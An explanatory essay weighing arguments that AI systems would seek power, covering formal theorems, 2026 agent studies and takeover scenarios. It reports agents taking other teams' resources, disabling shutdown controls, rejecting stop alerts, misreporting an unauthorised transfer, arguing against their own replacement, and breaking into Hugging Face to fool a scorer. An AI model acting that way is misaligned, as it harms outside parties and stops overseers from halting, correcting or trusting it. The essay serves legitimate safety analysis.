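In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization says that certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. When Bostrom states the instrumental convergence thesis, he infers the second claim from the first with the word "implying", but the argument for catastrophe needs the third.

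Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money and power, but few do so at great expense to others, and hardly anybody tries to rule the world. This is partly because they fear failure, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

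The example shows that Goal Realization does not imply Goal Pursuit, but it works only because Thorstad has scruples. An agent that wanted money for the same reasons but had none of his other values would rob the bank. The dispute is therefore about how likely an AI system is to lack such values or to give them too little weight.

The usual informal argument is that people will deploy misaligned systems and that misaligned systems will seize power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires much worse misalignment. The system might treat human disempowerment as far less bad than it is, or it might value some other goal so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh any harm to people. He calls the second possibility rapid swamping.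 For example, a paperclip maximiser that valued humanity's freedom as much as 10²⁰ paperclips could still gain by taking that freedom away, because the Earth contains enough material for sixty million times as many.

Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong. One agent learned to collect keys but ignore the chests they opened. Another, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head. But he objects that these systems were very simple, and that a system trained on a vast range of human writing is far less likely to pick up such a crude goal, citing an exchange with GPT-4o. This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes of that kind, but it is weaker evidence that a system cares about what it understands.

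Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point about degrees, and note that a state may seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Sharadin's objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* is more basic. Claims about what helps an agent's goals need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and he argues that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

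Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. An agent that already wanted to disempower people would resist being switched off, but this doesn't explain why it would want to disempower them in the first place. The theorem defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales.

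Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, which has many states and no exit, and where the agent moves freely between harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. In the toy case, with nine outcomes outside and one shutdown state, 10% of random agents choose shutdown. With 991 Dreamland states instead of the shutdown state, 99.1% choose Dreamland. Either this result is correct and people could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or something is wrong with the counting. The natural reply is that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it gives up on counting states as the way to predict behaviour.

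Defenders of the theorem can still say that differences in the outside world matter to many goals, while sheep-counting states are much alike. That is plausible and probably explains why the original result seems right, but it is an assumption about what agents are likely to want, and shuffling rewards does nothing to establish it.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding more crimes he could commit against her increases the number of shuffles in which he commits one, but it doesn't make him more likely to have turned out to be someone who would.

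### Random desires that converge on less

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligence's desires might be random and asks what would follow. In his model, every possible world is equally likely to satisfy the agent, whom he calls Sia. Her satisfaction with any world is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below it, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help predict how much she likes another.

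Under these assumptions, given any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For every set of desires that favours stealing the steel by some margin, an equally likely set favours leaving it alone by the same margin. Gallow concludes that most items on Bostrom's list are not convergent even in a weak sense.

He does find three biases. One is that if Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In his example with three acts, she chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. Another is that she tends to keep her present desires in many simple decisions. If she keeps them, she can choose between two outcomes, while a changed Sia would pick one of the two for her, so she is comparing one world with the better of two others. By the toy formula, she keeps her desires two times in three if the draws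 are identically distributed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

The remaining bias is towards acts that lead to more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for many days, she will almost certainly wait. This agrees with the toy case. The 50% result applies to acts with no choices after them, so it leaves out the main reason to want resources such as steel, which is what an agent can choose to do with them later.

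Gallow answers that having more choices is not the same as having more resources, or even as surviving. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. All else being equal, a Sia who settles on a plan in advance is much more likely to play than not, because only one plan stops immediately and many go on for a round or more. Eliminating humanity might also leave her with fewer choices, because other thinking agents keep presenting her with decisions.

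The roulette result depends on Sia having separate desires about surviving one, two and seven rounds. A paperclip maximiser would care about the number of rounds only if it affected the number of paperclips, and it would take the safe option. The example has much the same weakness as Dreamland, because splitting an outcome into finer pieces makes it more likely that an agent with random desires will like one of them best. Random desires about every detail of the world produce little convergence, but random desires about a few broad features, each achievable in many ways, produce much more. Either assumption could represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, and decision theory alone gives no reason to prefer one.

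### Are trained goals anything like random ones?

Companies train AI systems towards behaviour they want, which rules out a great many goals, so a system's goals are not a random pick from all possible ones. The question is which goals are still possible after training.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the best formal reply. They consider the training-compatible set, which contains all the goals that would have made an agent behave exactly as it did in training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit that behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

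Now suppose a trained agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or go on to any of *n* states that it can keep revisiting. None of these states came up in training, so changing their rewards doesn't affect whether a goal is compatible with the agent's behaviour in training. Any compatible goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one that avoids it by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for one of the other states. For example, if shutting down originally gave 5 and the other state gave 1, then after the swap the agent can collect 5 repeatedly by staying on, or 1 once by shutting down. There are *n* states to swap with, and each swap gives a different compatible goal. Leaving ties aside, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, the same fraction as in the toy case.

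Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that states and actions are finite, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent gives future rewards enough weight for repeat visits to a state to add up. The last assumption is that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

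The theorem depends mostly on the last of these and on the random pick. Together they imply that an agent which accepted shutdown in ten thousand training situations is no more likely to accept it in a new one. Real systems generalise from similar cases, and they would be useless if they didn't. Thorstad's objection also applies here, because the swapped goals fit the training data but training might rarely produce them. CoinRun gives some support to the other side, since the agent did generalise but learned the wrong feature. The theorem is a fair guide to situations where training provides no information about how the agent will behave, but nobody knows how many of those an advanced system would encounter.

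Rewards also may not describe a trained agent's goals. Turner, who led the work on shuffled rewards, later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will not in general pursue reward. If he is right, shuffling a reward function does not straightforwardly show what goals a trained agent could have had.

Another reply doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training may favour goals that lead to seeking power. A system with broad misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the goals that had produced it. After deployment, the system could seek power more directly. This would make dangerous goals more common than a random draw suggests, but only if the system already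 had such goals and understood its situation well enough to hide them.

Tarsney uses a random utility function to represent an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goals, not to claim that real goals are random. He allows that future systems might predictably dislike power or might use it well. Some might be averse to seeking power even where it would serve their other goals, in which case no tendency to seek it would be absolutely convergent. But he notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". If the tendency exists by default, developers need strong evidence before deployment that they have trained it out. Thorstad and Gallow have shown that the theorems do not establish that catastrophe is likely, but they have not shown that it is unlikely.

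### When power is nearly absolute

In Tarsney's terms, absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can choose its favourite outcome. The difficulty with vetoes and boosts also disappears. Absolute power includes every option that matters to any agent, so we can rank it at the top without knowing what kind of agent holds it.

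Real agents could never have absolute power, but being able to get any outcome with a probability of 99% would be almost as attractive. How much an agent would give up for that ability depends on what it already has. The hard-to-please agent with a boost expects 1/2 and would gain a great deal, whereas the easily pleased agent with a veto already expects 1 and has no reason to seek more power.

The odds matter as well. Give an agent a utility of 1 if it takes control and 0 if it tries and fails, and let *u* be what it expects if it leaves things as they are. Trying is better whenever

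$$p > u$$

where *p* is its chance of success. Suppose that agents differ in how content they are, with *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of agents that would try is then equal to *p*. With a 90% chance of success, 90% of them try, and with a 1% chance, 1% do. The even spread is an arbitrary choice, but other spreads give the same pattern as long as agents vary.

A paperclip maximiser is near the bottom of the scale, which is why it would gamble at almost any odds. Most agents would not, so a bid for control by an agent with many rivals is a sign of unusual goals. But an agent that was nearly certain to succeed might try even if its goals were ordinary. It would only have to want something better than what it had and care too little about the people in its way.

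Tarsney also concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It may be much less useful in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for such power, and where pursuing power is risky and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life. States that tolerate their competitors are in this second kind of world. They have reason to fear retaliation as well as to care about foreigners, so their restraint is weak evidence about how a state would behave if nobody could retaliate.

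An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. In that case, if a misaligned AI had nearly absolute power, people would have almost none.

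This is why the paperclip story depends on how far ahead the first superintelligence is. A superintelligence with equally capable rivals is unlikely to succeed at a takeover and has a lot to lose by trying, so the theorems give little reason to expect an attempt unless its goals are as extreme as a paperclip maximiser's. One that is far ahead of everyone else might have a good enough chance of success to try even if its goals are much more ordinary.

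## Do real AI systems behave like paperclip maximisers?

The theorems describe agents whose goals nobody knows. Today's most capable AI systems are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text. Researchers can test whether these models take a forbidden shortcut when it would help, and sometimes they do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on another company's computers. But the published tests have not found a model that puts one goal above everything else, as a paperclip maximiser does.

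### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model starts out as a predictor. Developers show it a passage of text with the next token (a word or part of one) hidden, and the model gives a probability to every candidate. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called its weights, to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The text comes from people with every kind of aim, so a good predictor has to be able to continue a sermon as well as a ransom note. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe models at this stage as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Each token leads to the next, but nothing steers the whole towards a chosen outcome.

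Developers then train the model further. In one kind of training, people or other models compare its answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more likely. In another, the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as fixing a faulty program, and training strengthens whatever steps led to success. This second kind helps the model work as an agent, taking many steps by itself to finish a job.

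Developers use a score to adjust a model's weights during training, but they do not give the finished model a formula to consult before it acts. The model ends up with a mixture of tendencies, such as finishing tasks, following instructions and avoiding certain harms, and its developers cannot tell from the weights which tendency it will follow in a new situation. A user who tells the model to make as many paperclips as possible only adds a sentence to its input. Yudkowsky's version of the story remains possible, because training that rewards passing a test may produce a model that tries to pass by any means available.

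### Do they take forbidden shortcuts?

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten recent models on seven office-style computing jobs. Each job had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's resources or disabling a shutdown control. The prompt did not point out the shortcut, but the agent could discover it from the available files and tools. Each model did every job three times under each of eight conditions. A program checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

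| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (out of 210) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with a vague rule | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical success and existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

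Where the rules allowed the shortcut, agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so usefulness clearly matters, as one would expect from Omohundro's argument. Those 18 cases broke no rule, so the 5.1% somewhat overstates the misconduct. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference.

Agents broke the rules most often when they could not finish the job honestly. In one of these jobs, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on a budget that was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

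Most runs ended more like GPT-5.5's. An agent that maximised task success, as the paperclip maximiser does paperclips, would have taken the shortcut in almost all of the 210 blocked runs, unless it expected a later penalty. The agents took it in 37. In a follow-up with two Google Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts in three of the blocked jobs from 13 of 18 runs to four. A reminder would not change the behaviour of a paperclip maximiser that already knew the rule.

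The same two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 original cases. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each, but a model with a true rate of 1.8% would also have none in that many runs about one time in twenty.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked more directly for power-seeking, which they defined as gaining resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what a task requires. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux machine and gave them ten jobs in a row. In some runs, they threatened the agent with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Across 2,800 jobs, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking and human reviewers upheld 40, or about 1.4% of jobs. By the AI judge's count, the rate was 2% without added pressure and 1% with the threat of termination alone.

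Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat, but by going back to repair jobs it had failed, and it said openly that it wanted to get above 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.6%, and Azarm and colleagues attribute much of that to confusion. The model would finish one job, see the name of the next in the queue and start work on instructions it had made up.

In some runs the researchers sent the agent a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. Claude's stated reason was that an attacker could have copied the code, while GPT-5.2 required a signed message, which the set-up had no way to provide. These are reasonable concerns for an administrator, and the researchers did not count the refusals as power-seeking. But when someone urgently needs to stop a system, a refusal motivated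 by caution is as much of a problem as one motivated by self-protection.

Both studies used short jobs, so they may have missed a good deal of behaviour that would appear in longer ones. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per job. They found power-seeking in 1% of jobs that took five steps or fewer and in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20, though Gemini's confusion may explain part of the increase.

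### What a refusal can show

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad describes putting this case to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everybody with tumours to speed up its research, it answered no, because it would be trying to save lives and end suffering, not "to create unnecessary harm".

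Thorstad was arguing against the assumption that an advanced system would need its goals stated as a crude formula, and the exchange is good evidence for his point. GPT-4o's answer took into account that people who ask for a cure for cancer also want to stay alive, although nobody had told it so. A system that can infer this much is unlikely to commit Russell's atrocity by taking an order too literally.

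Thorstad described the monstrous plan himself and asked for an opinion of it, so the answer is much weaker evidence about what a system would do. An agent at work has to notice for itself that a step is wrong, perhaps after hours of effort and with the permitted route closed. Most of the agents that took shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* had first opened the policy or another document that stated the limits. A few then misdescribed what they had done, and one Gemini model called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". Such mismatches show that a model's account of its conduct can be wrong, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that they do not prove deliberate deception.

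Training also rewards models for giving the right answer to questions like Thorstad's. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) suspect that training may teach models to deny any motive of self-preservation, so they looked for inconsistency instead of asking models about their motives. They had 23 models judge the same software upgrades twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. Most models let their role outweigh the upgrade's merits in more than 40% of cases. A model facing replacement would invent drawbacks to switching, then dismiss those drawbacks when it was the proposed replacement.

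Models may have learned this from people, who argue for keeping their jobs in much the same way. Recommending against one's replacement is also much milder than resisting it. But the result means that a model's stated indifference to being replaced is a poor predictor of how it will advise its owners.

The difficulty gets worse as systems become more capable. A superintelligence that intended to use people as test subjects would have a strong reason to give GPT-4o's answer. If safe and dangerous systems are equally likely to refuse in words, a refusal doesn't change the odds that a system is safe.

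### Steady pursuit or a hot mess?

A model may misbehave without pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's error comes from consistently aiming at the wrong result and how much from inconsistency.

Suppose a customer orders ten paperclips many times over. One machine always makes 14. Another makes six half the time and 14 the other half. Both are off by four every time, so both have an average squared error of 16. The first machine's error is all bias, the gap between its average result and the right one. The second machine is right on average, and its error is all variance, the scatter of its results around their own average. In general

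$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

The first machine scores 0 for incoherence and the second scores 1. A paperclip maximiser whose owner wanted ten paperclips would have a very large error but score close to 0 for incoherence.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more steps it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was true even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt.

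Making models larger did not reliably make them more coherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as incoherent as smaller models or more so, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The team concludes that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

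That is some evidence against the paperclip story, at least for models like the ones they tested, which date from 2025. But incoherence is a share of the error, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. A model can make fewer mistakes than its predecessor, score higher for incoherence and still have enough bias to do harm. The tasks also had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think training had aimed the models at the wrong ones. They acknowledge that a badly chosen training objective would add its own bias, which could dominate as models improve. The paperclip story is about something close to this, a very capable model with a badly chosen objective.

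They explain the result by arguing that systems that optimise a fixed goal make up a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so nobody should expect a model to become one without considerable effort. This is another counting argument, like the one about shuffled rewards, but training doesn't pick systems at random. Companies also put considerable effort into making agents that finish long jobs.

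Variance also shrinks when a system can correct itself. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers. They doubt this would work for an agent acting in the world, since it can rarely undo an action and start again. But such an agent can often check its work and try something else, and in July 2026 a large group of agents kept trying for days.

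### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started a series of cybersecurity tests that used tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within days, about 1,200 of the agents were using an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

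The agents were trying to get a passing score. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers was a lesser aim, since many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

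This is uncomfortably close to the paperclip maximiser in several ways. A test score is about as worthless to the rest of the world as a paperclip, and the agents harmed an outside company to get it. Their written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists access to shared infrastructure and credentials among their other reasons for joining. Both are useful for almost any purpose. The agents duplicated each other's work and quarrelled, but the group kept to one aim for days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long efforts become incoherent.

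The case also differs from the thought experiment in important ways. These were tests of hacking, so the agents already had instructions to break into something, and a bookkeeping task might never have led to an attack. According to Greenblatt, the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do that unless it thought it had already disqualified itself, as many of these agents did. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents had aims beyond the test.

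Their account has large gaps, however. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. They could not question the unreleased model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation also did not cover the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July.

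Claude models have done similar things on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the models got into real outside systems after someone mistakenly connected them to the internet. Their instructions had led them to believe they were in a simulation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

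How often models behave this way depends heavily on the situation. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In all of these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic normally adds.

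Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault could also describe a paperclip maximiser, although a maximiser's task never ends.

### Harmless because aligned, or because weak?

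Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe as low. The company had called it very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted. The rating rests on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that a severe misalignment running through all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

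METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but disagreed with much of the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and because of these its monitoring seemed weaker to them than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let it appear without redactions.

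If the reviewers are right, the good record of present models is little evidence that their successors will be safe. A weak paperclip maximiser would also have a good record, as Yudkowsky argued to Hibbard in 2003. Each more capable model therefore needs new evidence that it is safe, which tests of older, weaker models cannot provide.

### The machine that did settle the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, imagined a machine trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. To get more computing power, the machine takes over the Earth and turns the planet's resources into supercomputers.

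On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude did not seize power stations or other people's resources to find the proof.

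Minsky's warning applies to a machine that wants the answer above all else and is powerful enough to seize the planet if that would help. Claude met neither condition. Alpöge guided the approach, although he said Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Once the checks had succeeded, people could treat the problem as solved, whereas a machine that valued only certainty might have gone on to build more computers to check the checker, like the machine that never finishes counting its million paperclips. Claude produced the proof without seizing resources, which shows that it is not such a machine, or at least that it could not act like one, but does not show what such a machine would do.

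The proof does count against the cruder idea that any system clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis must be an agent that takes whatever it needs. People can evidently get results like this without giving a system an unbounded goal, which weakens one reason for thinking that somebody will eventually build a maximiser.

The peaceful outcome also fits the experiments. Agents broke the rules mostly when they had no honest way to finish, and the trouble at OpenAI began with tasks nobody could have solved. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard to prove, but a proof existed, and Claude could help to find it with the computing power people were willing to supply. It would be far more revealing to test a much more capable system that needed a thousand times as much computing power as its owners would give it and knew where to get the rest.

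## Why might the first superintelligence be the only one that matters?

People might be able to run a test like that only once. When a bridge collapses, engineers find out why and build the next one better. A superintelligence with the wrong goals, if it were far enough ahead of everyone else, could prevent anybody from building the next one. The argument for this has five premises:

1. One system reaches superhuman ability before its rivals.
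2. Its lead is large in capability, even if it is short in time.
3. It can turn that lead into control of the world.
4. It has reason to do so.
5. It can then stop rivals from arising.

If all five hold and the system is misaligned, later systems cannot change the outcome, even if they are better designed. Discovering how to make a superintelligence safe would not help, even if it happened only a month later.

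Being first is not enough. The Soviet Union launched a satellite almost four months before the United States did, but those months gave it no power to keep American satellites out of orbit. The argument needs a lead in capability, and a short lead in time can provide one if progress is fast. If capability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *t* months ahead leads by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}$$

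If AI capability doubles every year, a project with a three-month lead is 19% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. No single number really measures capability, but this is why people who expect AI to speed up its own development worry about leads that would hardly matter in another industry.

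Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could get decisively ahead without any sudden jump in technology. The usual objection, as Kokotajlo summarises it, is that sudden jumps are rare and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. On this view, other projects would be only slightly behind the leader and could form coalitions against it.

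### From an unrivalled machine to a singleton

Bostrom made this claim in the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip story. He reasoned that the first superintelligence would plan better than anyone else and could develop technologies nobody else had, so it would "quite possibly" have no rivals. It could kill all other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their attempts to interfere. He thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, and that the new technologies would probably include weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. If the change were that fast, even a close competitor could end up far behind. But Bostrom called the paper a cartoonish sketch, and he did not discuss how close the competitors might be or what they would do in the meantime.

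*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A paperclip maximiser that had taken over the Earth would qualify if there were no independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach.

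A democratic world republic would also be a singleton. Bostrom's other examples include a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a moral code, if it spread everywhere and people had an interest in enforcing it. A machine singleton might do little except guarantee security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life.

He thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races, but a bad one would be worse than a bad national government, because there would be no independent countries to provide the usual remedies. When a single country ruins its economy, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its citizens a better way.

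Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend towards larger units of organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international bodies. His claim is much weaker than the claim that the first superintelligence will become a singleton. He would be right if thousands of superintelligent systems formed a federation five centuries from now, even if the first of them never had any special power.

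Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* connects the first system more closely to the singleton. It defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A participant quoted this definition in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of the same reading group on the book. An agent could have such an advantage without using it to form a singleton. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to take over the world, and Walker's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI.

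The leader's advantage would have to be enormous. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told Grace's group that a 1,000-fold increase in productivity would still leave a project smaller than the world's militaries. It would have given a team with a billion-dollar budget the output of a trillion-dollar one, when the world was spending about $1.8 trillion a year on its armed forces. A 10,000-fold increase would have raised the team's output to about an eighth of the world economy's. Christiano was answering a participant who had argued that a project could win without outproducing everybody, by stealing or by controlling a well-chosen part of the economy. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. But he agreed that very fast progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

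### Would a good first system settle the matter?

A benevolent system might also have reason to take control. Someone in Grace's group observed that a system could care only about others and still want to stay in charge to prevent murder and torture.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with people who conclude that the right side should hurry to build superintelligence first. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, another page on their book's website, they argue that nobody currently knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend, and that an AI doesn't simply pick up the preferences of whoever is closest to it. If they are right, well-meaning people who built superintelligence first would lose along with everyone else.

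Even a safe first system might not be the only one that matters, because other developers could still build dangerous ones. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. He therefore thinks the leader would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anybody from building a dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, although he offers this only as a rough measure of the power required and does not recommend it.

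Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. In his view, aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually by helping with safety research, demonstrating the risks convincingly and taking up the resources that a dangerous system would need to grow. Governments would also rightly see a company with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, whatever its plans.

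The argument is therefore stronger for a misaligned first system than for a safe one, because a misaligned system that could take over would determine the future by doing so, while a safe one would determine it only if somebody then dealt with later systems.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also says that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone operates an AI intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is unaligned. He thinks nearly all the danger comes from having to succeed the first time. He believes that with unlimited tries, people would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years.

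In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call the two sides of this line Before and After. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can test safely only Before, and whatever they achieve must still work After. The book's website compares this to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country after a trial run as mock dictator of your town. Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

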